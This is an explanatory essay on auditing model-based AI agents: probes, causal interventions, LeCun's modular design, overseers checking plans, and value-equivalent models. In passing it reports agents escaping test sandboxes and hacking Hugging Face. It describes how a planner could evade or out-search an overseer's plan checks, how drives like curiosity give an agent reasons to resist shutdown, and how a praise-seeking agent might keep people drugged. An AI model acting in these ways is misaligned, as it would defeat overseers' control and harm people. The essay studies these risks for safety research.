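# Can humans audit what a model-based agent believes and wants?

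## What a model-based agent is and what auditing it requires

A model-based agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using predictions from a model of its environment. It may steer a robot, play a game or control a machine. Before acting, it can predict the probable result of each available action and choose the action whose result scores best. The idea predates artificial intelligence as a field. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting. In current agents the model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its job well.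 People don't write the model's contents by hand, and they can't tell what it contains just by looking at the weights.

Auditing such an agent means finding out what it believes and wants from its internals as well as its behaviour. Here, an agent's beliefs are just the facts its internal states encode and the consequences its model predicts, and its goal is just whatever it chooses actions to maximise. Some researchers expect model-based agents to be easier to inspect than other kinds because their beliefs and goal are separate, at least in the design.

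### The parts of a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by a short road over a drawbridge or a longer one through a park. Its camera produces millions of numbers a second, most of them about shadows and shop signs. An *encoder* compresses this stream into a *latent state*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents the robot's situation. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes this step as $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of the agent's observations and actions up to time $t$, $\phi$ is the encoder and $z_t$ is the latent state. The history matters because the robot cannot see the bridge from the depot and has to rely on what it saw earlier. Training does not reserve a particular number for the bridge, so information about it may be spread across fifty numbers and mixed with information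 about traffic, or it may be missing.

A *transition model* takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. It is the core of the robot's *world model*, the part of an agent (or the information in it) that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Running the transition model repeatedly on its own output produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states. The robot can predict a whole trip across town this way without moving. Each step starts from the previous prediction, including its mistakes, so errors can build up.

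The remaining parts concern the robot's goals. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as plus 10 for a delivery and minus 1 for every street. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *search* procedure combines all these parts to pick the next turn.

### The decision problem in numbers

Researchers usually describe a problem like the robot's as a Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is after each action, a rule for the reward, a distribution of starting states and a discount. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards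 count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now.

The value of a state then follows from the values of its neighbours. One step of recomputing it is a *Bellman update*:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

The new value of state $s$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, averaged over the actions $a$ possible under the policy $\pi$ and the next states possible under the transition rule $T$.

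Suppose the robot is at the fork between the two roads, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of $-1$ for taking either road. The bridge road leads with probability 0.8 to a lowered bridge, a state with value 8, and with probability 0.2 to a raised one, with value 3. The average is 7, so a policy of taking the bridge road gives the fork a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 7 = 5.3$. The park road always leads to a state with value 6, which gives the fork a value of only $-1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 4.4$, so the robot should take the bridge road.

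Either of two small changes would send the robot through the park. If the transition model puts the chance of a raised bridge at 0.5, the value of the bridge road drops to 3.95. If the chance stays at 0.2 but the bridge road now costs 2, perhaps because the owner objects to the toll, its value drops to 4.3. The first is a change of belief and the second a change of goal, but an observer would see the robot take the same turn in both cases. The behaviour would differ only later. After a week of seeing the bridge down, a robot with the pessimistic belief should revise it and go back to the bridge road, while a robot avoiding the toll would keep going through the park. Being able to tell these cases apart sooner is a good part of the reason to look inside the robot. An auditor would need to look for goals as well as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations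 in LLMs* that a person who acquires more true beliefs should get better at whatever she is doing, but that without her goals one can't predict much about what she will do.

### Search, and agents that do without a model

Looking one street ahead is rarely enough. In a *tree search*, the robot uses the transition model to predict where each possible turn leads, then does the same from each predicted state. Where the search stops, the value function estimates the value of everything that would come after. Bellman-style updates carry these estimates back along the branches, usually favouring the best action at each fork, until every turn available now has a score. Three choices at each of ten crossings make 59,049 routes, so many agents use a *policy prior*, a learned guess at good actions, to choose where to search first. The robot takes the best-scoring turn, observes where it ended up, and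 searches again.

A *model-free agent* learns to act without being given or learning a separate model of its environment. Moerland and colleagues describe a model as "reversible access" to the environment's workings, which means the agent can return to the same state as often as it likes and try another action. A model-free robot has to drive down a street to find out where the street leads, and then has to continue from there. Over many such trips, it learns a policy or a value function for the whole town. Classical planning keeps a solution only for states near the current one and can discard it after the move. The survey reserves the name "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that have both a model and a learned policy or value function. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game as its model and learns the policy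 and value function that guide its search.

The labels "model-based" and "model-free" describe how engineers built an agent. They don't guarantee what it learned in training, so an auditor has to measure that. A model-free robot might learn something that works as a map of the town because a map helps with deliveries, and a module named "transition model" might encode much less of the town than its name suggests.

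### Probes and causal interventions

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the robot's latent state encodes the position of the bridge. She can build a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the latent state by a weight and adds up the results. She records the latent state at the fork on several thousand trips, along with whether the bridge was up, and fits the probe to most of these records. If the probe also predicts the bridge's position correctly on the remaining trips, the latent state contains that information in an easily extracted form.

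*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a high probe score can mislead. The probe may detect something correlated with the quantity instead of the quantity itself. For example, if the bridge opens every morning at eight, the probe may be detecting the time. A large and flexible probe may also compute the quantity itself rather than read it from the agent, or it may fit noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much higher the score is on the real ones. A low score is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe.

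The most serious gap for an audit is that the rest of the agent may never use what the probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three internal units. Unit A holds $i + j$, unit B holds $i + j + k$, and unit C holds $k$. The output copies unit B and gives A and C a weight of zero. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, unit A holds 5 and the output is 9. A probe on unit A recovers $i + j$ perfectly, so an auditor might well conclude that the network first adds two numbers and then the third. But if she overwrites the 5 with 500, the output is still 9. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the disconnect between the probe and the original network, since the probe's score shows what the probe can extract but not what the network does.

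Overwriting unit A is a *causal intervention*, a change made to internal activity or weights to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues describe several kinds. An auditor can remove information. If $w$ is the list of weights in a linear probe and $h$ is the internal state, then

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

is the same state without its component along $w$, and the probe now returns one and the same answer for every trip. She can also *patch*: take the bridge-related component of the latent state from a trip when the bridge was up, and insert it at the fork on a trip when the bridge is down. Or she can *steer*, by adding some multiple of $w$ to the state and watching which way the behaviour moves.

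For any of these to count as evidence, the auditor has to predict the result beforehand. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) requires altering one intended factor, leaving the rest as intact as possible, and testing the result against a prediction of which way behaviour will shift. For example, the auditor might predict that the robot will turn towards the park after the patch. If it merely drives worse, the auditor may have damaged something. A useful control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions and see whether that does as much harm.

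Interventions can also give misleading results. Removing information may leave the robot's behaviour unchanged even if the robot was using it, because the robot may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same decision by another pathway. The numbers that encode the robot's belief about the bridge may also encode its belief about the traffic, so one edit could change both.

### Four questions for an audit

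With these tools, an auditor can put four questions to any agent:

1. Is the representation *readable*? Can a human, with a probe or some other method, tell what it encodes?
2. Is it *faithful*? Do the model's states keep the relevant facts about the environment, and do they change as the environment does?
3. Does it *drive the action*? If the representation changes, does the behaviour change accordingly?
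4. Can the goal be *changed separately*, with the rest of the agent left as it was?

Philosophers have proposed similar criteria. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that an internal pattern represents a property when it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle be wrong. Probes test whether the information is present, and interventions test whether the system uses it. The question of faithfulness depends on the third condition, because a state that could not be wrong about the bridge would not be a belief about it. The answers are matters of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein say of their own standards for belief. For example, a robot's model may be accurate in the town centre and poor in the suburbs.

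An agent can pass on readability and fail on faithfulness. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. Her visual system carries as much information as before, yet she reaches left for an object on her right. Suppose a technician refits the robot's camera so that it delivers a mirror image. A probe that the auditor fits afterwards, with correct labels, will learn the mirrored code and may score perfectly, but the robot's transition model learned the old code and will predict the wrong street for every turn. Faithfulness can also fail when the agent predicts the future. The latent state may correctly record that the bridge is up, while the transition model wrongly predicts that it will stay up all week. To catch that, the auditor has to compare rollouts with what happens, because a probe on the present state won't detect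 the error.

A belief can be readable and true and still have no effect on what the agent does. For example, the robot's world model may correctly predict that the bridge will be raised, but if the policy prior gives the park road almost no probability, the search never examines that route. The robot then drives to the river and waits, while an auditor who had looked only at the world model would have predicted that it would take the park road. Conversely, a latent state could in principle govern every turn the robot takes but contain nothing that humans have a word for.

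The robot's goal sits in at least three places, the reward, the value function and the policy prior, and rewriting the reward changes only one of them. Suppose the owner rewrites the reward so that the robot collects empty crates from customers' back yards instead of delivering parcels to their front doors. The value function still estimates how well deliveries will go, and the policy prior still points the search towards front doors. A search that looks only a few streets ahead gets most of its scores from the old value function, so the robot may keep heading for the front doors. The world model may also lack information the new job needs. Baker and colleagues observe that the texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find the way through but does help it find a place to climb out. Similarly, an encoder trained on deliveries may have discarded everything about back yards, in which case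 no change to the reward will let the robot plan a route to the crates.

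## The argument that separate modules make an agent legible

The hope that auditors can inspect an agent one part at a time owes much to a design that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published in June 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun (2022) starts by observing that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that driving too fast in a turn ends badly. The teenager already has a model of how heavy objects move, and LeCun wants machines to learn such models largely by watching. He calls the text a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere. His own contribution is mostly the way he combines them.

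### The modules

The *perception* module is an encoder that estimates the current state of the world. The *world model* fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of a sequence of actions. While the delivery robot is still at the depot, the world model would estimate whether the bridge is up and then predict where each route leads. It predicts latent states rather than images, so it can leave out details such as the leaves on the trees. It also takes an extra input that stands for whatever the robot can't know, and different values of this input produce different possible futures.

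The *cost* module gives each state a number that LeCun calls energy or "discomfort". The agent tries to keep it low, so it works like a reward with the sign reversed. The cost has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The terms $IC_i$ make up the *intrinsic cost*. Engineers write these by hand, and training never changes them. A robot's terms might penalise a low battery or a force that could damage its arm. The terms $TC_j$ make up the *critic*, a trainable network that predicts the intrinsic cost of later states and so acts as a value function. It learns from the agent's memory of past states and their costs.

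The *actor* chooses the actions. In what LeCun calls Mode-2, it proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then alters the sequence to lower the total, and repeats this until it finds a good plan. It carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result, and plans again. Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control. Because every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would affect the total cost. When that calculation doesn't help, the actor can use a tree search instead.

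The agent can also act in Mode-1, where a policy chooses an action directly from the perceived state without using the world model or the cost module. Planning is slow, and the agent's single world model can serve only one task at a time. LeCun therefore proposes training the policy to imitate the planner's choices, so that skills that once needed planning become automatic.

Finally, the *configurator* prepares the other modules for the current task. It sets subgoals and chooses the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ in the cost. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

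### Safety by design

LeCun writes little about safety in the 2022 paper. He requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", and mentions that some of its terms could act as guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary from four months earlier, gives violating hard-coded behavioural constraints as an example of an intrinsic cost.

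The claim had grown by March 2024, when LeCun described systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning" in his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). The planner minimises a task cost together with guardrail costs, and the guardrails apply to every state in the predicted trajectory. LeCun repeated the claim in a February 2025 talk in Paris, which the blog post *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

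Suppose a delivery robot's planner assigns a time penalty of 4 to cutting across a playground and 7 to going round it. A guardrail term adds 20 to the penalty for any predicted state in which the robot is among children. Cutting across now has a total penalty of 24, so the robot goes round. This kind of safety is attractive because the robot doesn't need a training example for every playground in town.

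However, the guardrail scores only the predicted latent state. If the world model wrongly predicts an empty playground, or if the latent state doesn't encode children at all, the shortcut has a cost of 4 and the robot takes it. The guardrail term itself is fixed, but the configurator chooses its weight. At a weight of 0.1, the shortcut's cost is $4 + 0.1 \times 20 = 6$, which is less than the cost of going round. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control, and he suggests allowing only a simple reweighting. Even so, calling a cost term immutable overstates the protection it gives if a learned module can lower its weight.

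"Fine-tuning" in the slogan refers to large language models, which learn to continue text and then receive further training to behave acceptably. LeCun argues in his slides that these models can't be made reliable. If each piece of text has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ pieces is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, that is 37%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, which is a poor description of models that now prove mathematical theorems. The same objection applies to LeCun's own design, since errors can also build up over a long rollout. Replanning after every action helps the robot drive well, but it doesn't make the later steps of the current plan more accurate for someone who has to approve that plan.

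LeCun now chairs AMI Labs. On its website, the company promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". It hopes to sell to industries such as robotics, process control and healthcare. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that the company has raised over $1 billion, and that LeCun told his audience there in April that agents which can't predict the consequences of their actions might be dangerous. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September an AMI vice president described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products.

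In the autumn LeCun applied the same view to a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, including the one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling such incidents "totally preventable" and blaming "leaky" sandboxes. On 12 October he told a meeting in Seoul that better system architecture and security engineering could control the risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. He may be right about the sandboxes, but that diagnosis concerns how agents are contained, not how they choose their actions, so these incidents are no evidence that an agent with his architecture would behave better.

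### Checking a plan before it runs

Soon after the 2022 paper came out, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, made a stronger case for the design than LeCun had. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that interpretability "becomes much easier" if the agent plans explicitly with a model that only predicts. Every Mode-2 action then has a clear causal explanation, which is that the model predicted the action would lead to a low-cost state. An overseer who can read the model's states can therefore see what the agent is about to do and stop any plan that contains a catastrophic state before the agent acts on it.

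In the robot's case, the overseer would receive the planned route as a sequence of predicted states, decode each one, and look for states such as "robot on the bridge while it opens". She wouldn't need to know why the planner selected the route. This is an advantage over auditing a model-free agent, where she might have only the next action and a large amount of internal activity to examine.

But the check has to cover more than one sequence of states, because LeCun's world model predicts different futures for different values of its unknown input. If that input can take two values at each step, a 20-step plan has $2^{20}$ possible trajectories, or about a million. LeCun suggests pruning them, but the agent could easily prune one that leads to an unlikely disaster. The critic also estimates all cost beyond the last predicted state as a single number, which gives an overseer no states to inspect.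 An overseer could therefore check every state in a robot's plan for the next 20 streets and miss a danger on the twenty-first.

The post concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the overseer's checks and avoid them, but says the defender still has "a big advantage". According to the post, safety would also depend heavily on how much power the deployer gives the agent, how far ahead they let it plan, and how well they check it. Its rule of thumb is that each extra "nine" of reliability, say from 99% to 99.9%, would take ten times the resources. Plan-checking would then resemble safety work on self-driving cars, where engineers understand the components fairly well but still have to keep testing how those components interact.

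### Reading only the world model

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on the same forum, argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that tools for reading and editing an advanced AI's world model would be enough to make it safe, even if its plans and values remained opaque.

He reasons that people care about abstract things, such as someone's wellbeing, while the quantities that are easy to train on are shallow, such as whether a camera detects a smile. If engineers could find the abstract concept inside the world model, they could define a goal in terms of it and train the AI further towards that goal. They could also keep only the world model, and either train a new policy on it or write a search procedure for it by hand. This would remove any unwanted goals the old policy had acquired. A readable model would also help engineers redirect an existing search, since it would at least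 supply the new target.

Ruthenis expects an agent's concepts to resemble human ones because of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which he associates with John Wentworth. An abstraction is a summary of a complicated system that keeps only the information that matters outside that system. The hypothesis is that the world largely determines which summaries are efficient. If so, different learners should arrive at much the same concepts, and an AI's concepts should make sense to humans.

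The ideal gas law illustrates this. To predict the pressure in a tank, you need the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas, but not the position of every molecule. Any efficient predictor of pressure would therefore benefit from finding something like temperature. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, discusses this law because LeCun's world models are also supposed to discard what they can't predict. But LeCun's other example suggests a difficulty. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions quite well for centuries before they put the Sun at the centre, and someone looking for orbits around the Sun in the older account would not have found them. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the newer account is simpler and that efficient learners should converge on it. That may be so, but an auditor has to read the model she has, which may not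 have converged yet.

Ruthenis also expects the world model to store its concepts in a consistent format, because a planner and many learned habits all have to retrieve information from it. If it does, researchers could work out the encoding once and read the whole model, instead of deciphering one concept at a time. He sees no similar reason for the insides of the AI's habits to be orderly.

Ruthenis also cites an experiment that, for now, counts against his view. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have mentioned it. Ruthenis suspects partly that researchers haven't yet found the unified world model and partly that only more capable systems will develop one. Either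 could be true.

Ruthenis distinguishes the world model's store of concepts from its "simulation engine", which runs imagined scenarios. He says most of his arguments apply to the store, and he is less certain that people could follow a simulation perfectly. This uncertainty matters for plan-checking because an overseer checking a plan is trying to read such a simulation.

### The argument in five premises

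Put together, the case for legibility depends on five claims, each of which experiments can test.

1. *The world model is a separate part of the agent.* Researchers can attach a different planner to a trained world model and see whether the predictions are still useful. They can also look for planning in a network that nobody gave a world model, such as one trained to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. If they find it there, the engineers' diagram is a poor guide to where an agent keeps its beliefs.

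2. *A human can decode the model's states.* Probes on the latent states of trained agents test this directly. A world model written as ordinary computer code would need no probe, so it matters how much of the world people can capture that way.

3. *The model's predictions are true.* The test is to compare rollouts with what happens, including for actions that the agent seldom takes. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model, is a useful case because its training doesn't require the model to reproduce the board. Theory permits a gap here too, since two models can be value-equivalent, giving the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions, while predicting different states.

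4. *The plan comes from those predictions.* If a researcher changes a predicted state, the agent's action should change in the way she expects. She can also switch the search off. An agent that then acts exactly as before was probably relying on its policy.

5. *The goal sits in its own module.* A researcher can alter the goal, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent pursues the new goal as competently as the old one. Attempts to do this inside trained networks are the relevant evidence.

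Different proposals need different premises. Plan-checking needs the first four but not the fifth, because the overseer only has to stop a bad plan, not repair the agent that made it. Ruthenis's option of building a new agent around an old world model needs only the first three, since it supplies a new planner and a new goal. LeCun's guardrails don't need a human to read anything while the agent is running, but whoever writes a guardrail has to know which latent states mean, for example, that a child is nearby. Those states must also keep the same meaning. Perception and the world model keep learning, and if their encoding changes, a fixed cost term will still score states by the old encoding.

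### Early objections

The plan-checking post itself raises the possibility that training will make the modules' roles overlap. If engineers train the whole agent end to end, adjusting every module at once to improve the agent's behaviour, the world model or the configurator may learn an implicit policy. Suppose the park road is usually the better choice for the delivery robot, for a reason its cost module misses. Training on successful deliveries could teach the world model to predict a raised bridge too often, because that error sends the planner through the park. The robot would deliver more parcels, but its beliefs about the bridge would become less accurate.

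A reader pointed out that LeCun never says the agent would be trained end to end, and the post's author corrected the text. In the 2022 paper, the world model learns mainly by predicting observations, so training pushes it toward accuracy whatever the agent wants. But I would not rely heavily on the correction.

LeCun also writes that the agent can send the gradient of the cost back through the world model "for planning, reasoning, and learning". Planning with the gradient changes only the proposed actions, but learning from it changes the world model in whatever direction lowers the cost. The configurator also has to learn how to adjust the other modules, so some of the modules will probably adapt to one another. Engineers could avoid much of this by training the world model on prediction alone and then freezing it, but the agent would then stop learning about the town.

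Even if the modules stay distinct, an overseer has no plan to check when the agent acts in Mode-1, because it acts by reflex without predicting future states. The deployer could forbid Mode-1 for dangerous actions and accept a slower agent.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has a different worry. He expects the world model to consist of a vast number of unlabeled learned concepts. The robot might have one for how wet leaves slow its wheels on the park road, and thousands more that no human has a word for. Someone would have to work out what each one means, and the robot would keep adding more. A commenter on the plan-checking post likewise calls interpretability "extraordinarily hard if not impossible" in this design, but expects it to be even harder in others.

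The post's reply is that decoding a predicted state is still much easier than decoding a model-free agent's goals from the activity of its policy network. Ruthenis would add that a consistent format could save people from labelling concepts one by one. An overseer may also need only the concepts relevant to catastrophes, though she can't be sure in advance which those are. LeCun tells Manyika that search should take place in an abstract continuous space and not in language, which would make the overseer's job harder because she would have no written chain of reasoning to start from.

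Byrnes thinks the separation is useful even if the world model and the critic are both illegible, because engineers know where each one is stored, what it does and how it learns, and can design interventions accordingly. He also thinks a world model is unlikely to secretly develop into a planner with aims of its own. He mainly fears that every module will work as designed and the agent will still make a dangerous plan, because nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost.

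Some of the drives that LeCun suggests, such as hunger and curiosity, give an agent reasons to resist being switched off. Byrnes argues that removing them wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and almost any ambitious goal gives an agent similar reasons to keep operating and gain resources. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding human praise rewarding. Byrnes considers building such a drive by having people rate videos of the agent's interactions, training a network to predict their ratings, and freezing that network inside the cost module. An agent with this cost might do best by keeping people drugged and grateful, or it might find strange images that the frozen network happens to rate highly. The planner searches for whatever scores well, so it will tend to find cases where the score is wrong.

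Commenters on the plan-checking post read LeCun as relying more on safeguards that let humans recover when an AI behaves badly than on getting its values right beforehand. The plan check fits that approach because the overseer only has to recognise a catastrophe, so nobody has to write down everything that people value.

But a planner's search can exploit errors in a plan check, just as it can exploit errors in a cost function. Suppose an automated checker misses one bad plan in a thousand, and the agent responds to each rejection by proposing another bad plan. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand such plans gets through is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The checker is much safer if a rejection stops the agent and brings in a human than if it lets the planner try again.

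## Value equivalence: how a wrong model can plan correctly

An overseer who checks a plan relies on the model's predictions being true. But a model can give a planner exactly the right numbers while predicting events that never happen. A delivery robot could therefore choose good routes even if its model's predictions about the roads were badly wrong. Some designers deliberately train models in a way that allows such false predictions, because the resulting models can be smaller and easier to learn.

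### Same updates, different predictions

The standard definition comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For them a model is a pair $m = (r, p)$, where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. Each policy $\pi$ then has a *Bellman operator*,

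$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

which is the Bellman update from the robot's fork in the road, applied to every state at once. The operator takes a function $v$ that gives each state a number, and it returns an updated function. Any such function will do, including a poor estimate of future reward.

Now choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. A second model $\tilde m$ has operators of its own, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Grimm and colleagues call the two models *value equivalent* for these sets when the equation

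$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$$

holds for every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ combined with every function $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same result from either model, in every state. The models can predict different next states. If they predict the same rewards, they only need to give the same average of $v$ over the next states.

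Suppose a robot that crosses an old bridge is equally likely to end up in a collapse, a state with value 0, or on the far bank, a state with value 10. The robot's model predicts that crossing always leads to a ferry, a state with value 5. There is no immediate reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The true value of crossing is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10) = 4.5$, and the value computed from the model is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. If the model is right about everything else, the robot will make the same choices with it as with a perfect model.

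An overseer who searches the robot's plan for a collapse will find none. Her probe may be working perfectly, since the predicted state really is the ferry state. The prediction is wrong, but she can't tell that from the robot's driving, which is good.

Value equivalence limits what a model can leave out of its predictions. If the bridge were certain to collapse, the true average would be 0, and no mixture of states worth more than 0 has that average. The model would have to predict either the collapse or some other state worth 0, but there may be many such states. A robot whose reward counts only parcels might give a collapse the same value as a dead battery, even if people are standing on the bridge. Value equivalence only guarantees accuracy about differences that matter to the agent's own goal, and an overseer checks plans largely to catch what that goal leaves out.

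The missing collapse also causes trouble when someone changes the goal. Suppose the owner now scores a collapse at $-100$ and every other state at 0. The true value of crossing becomes $0.9 \times 0.5 \times (-100) = -45$, but the model gives 0 because the ferry scores 0. If a detour has a value of $-1$, a planner that uses this model will take the bridge, even though the true value of crossing is $-45$. The fault lies in the model rather than the new goal or the search, because a model fitted to one goal may leave out what another goal needs.

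This is a problem for Ruthenis's suggestion of keeping an AI's world model and attaching a new planner to it, and for any attempt to redirect an agent by changing only its goal. Further training could correct the prediction, because the ferry and the gamble now have different values. But the robot would first need to experience bridge collapses under the new scoring, or have records of earlier ones.

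### Why designers want such models

The usual way to learn a model is *maximum likelihood*, which adjusts the model to make the next states in the data as probable as possible. This trains the model to predict shop signs and falling leaves as well as roads. A network of limited size can't predict everything, and Grimm and colleagues argue that its capacity should go to what matters for planning. They prove that maximum likelihood can miss a model that is exact for planning, even when the agent could represent it.

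Their proof can be adapted to the robot. Suppose its model stores only one number for the fork, $\theta$, the probability that the robot is still there after one step. The model divides the remaining probability equally among the depot, the market and the station. In reality the robot stays with probability 0.1, reaches the depot with probability 0.2 and the market with probability 0.7, and never reaches the station. Maximum likelihood gives $\theta = 0.1$, which puts the chance of reaching the depot at 0.3. If only the depot has any value, the planner's estimate is 50% too high. Setting $\theta = 0.4$ gives the depot the correct probability, $(1 - 0.4)/3 = 0.2$, but the model then predicts that the robot will stay at the fork four times as often as it does.

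Grimm and colleagues also tested the two approaches. They collected data with a random policy, used it to learn models by each method, and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The tasks were a grid of four rooms, a simple game called catch, and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies. In the first two tasks, the advantage was especially clear when the model's capacity was tightly limited.

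The idea is still in use. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a planning system that learns to reach goals from recorded data. Its predicted states don't have to match the real future states. They only have to lie on the right *level set* of the value function, meaning the set of all states with a given value. The designers see this as an advantage because it may widen the range of usable models. But for an overseer, two states with the same value can be very different.

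### Adding policies and functions

A designer can make a model more faithful by requiring agreement on more policies and functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding either one never enlarges the set of equivalent models. The true model always belongs to the set, provided the agent can represent it. When $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal{V}$ every function, only the true model remains, and if the agent's network is too small to represent it, no model satisfies all the requirements.

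Two models that agree on a set of functions also agree on every weighted sum of those functions, so adding a function has an effect only if it isn't such a sum. Covering the policies is easier, because with two actions it is enough to include one policy that always takes the first and one that always takes the second.

A small example shows how much freedom a model has to be wrong. Suppose a world has 4 states and 2 actions, and the rewards are known. For each of the 8 combinations of state and action, the model needs 4 probabilities, one for each next state. These must add up to 1, so only 3 of them are free, which makes 24 free numbers in all. With both policies included, each new function adds one equation per combination, because the model must get the function's average over next states right. The first independent non-constant function therefore leaves at most 16 free numbers, the second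 at most 8, and the third 0. The first two counts are upper limits because probabilities can't be negative, which may rule out further models.

Grimm and colleagues state the general bound as

$$\dim\big[\mathbb{P}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})\big] \le |\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big),$$

where $\mathbb{P}(\Pi,\mathcal{V})$ is the set of equivalent transition models, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of independent policies and $k$ the number of independent functions. With $m = 2$ this is $4(8 - 2k)$. It gives the figures 16, 8 and 0 if $k$ also counts the constant function, which has the same value in every state. Any two models agree on that function for free, because their probabilities add up to 1. Including it raises $k$ to 2, 3 and 4. Leaving it out gives a bound of 24 after the first non-constant function, which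 is correct but too loose to be useful.

The policies matter as well as the functions. If $\Pi$ contains only one policy, and that policy always takes the same action in a given state, the model can predict anything about the other action. In this small world, that leaves 3 free numbers for each of the 4 untested state-action pairs, or 12 in total, no matter how many functions the designer adds. An overseer who uses the model to learn why the robot avoids a certain road could be relying on arbitrary predictions about that road.

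In a world with a million states, pinning the model down completely would take 999,999 independent non-constant functions, but catching the collapse takes only one. The designer can add a function that is 1 for a collapse and 0 for everything else. Its average is the probability of a collapse, so an equivalent model must set that probability to 0.5. If the collapse, the ferry and the far bank are the only possible results, the original values then require the far bank to have the remaining 0.5, and the plan no longer includes the ferry.

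So a designer could build an overseer's concerns into the training of the model. But she would have to think of them beforehand, and the extra function only corrects predictions one step ahead. To get the chance of a collapse in two steps right, the model must also correctly average another function, which gives the chance of a collapse one step later from each possible next state. Longer plans need more such functions.

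### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves the designer to choose the functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove that choice by using only the value functions of actual policies. If you apply a policy's Bellman operator over and over, the result approaches the policy's true value function $v_\pi$, whatever function you started with. They therefore compare the model with the environment after $k$ updates instead of one, and let $k$ grow without limit. A model is *proper value equivalent* with respect to $\Pi$ if

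$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,$$

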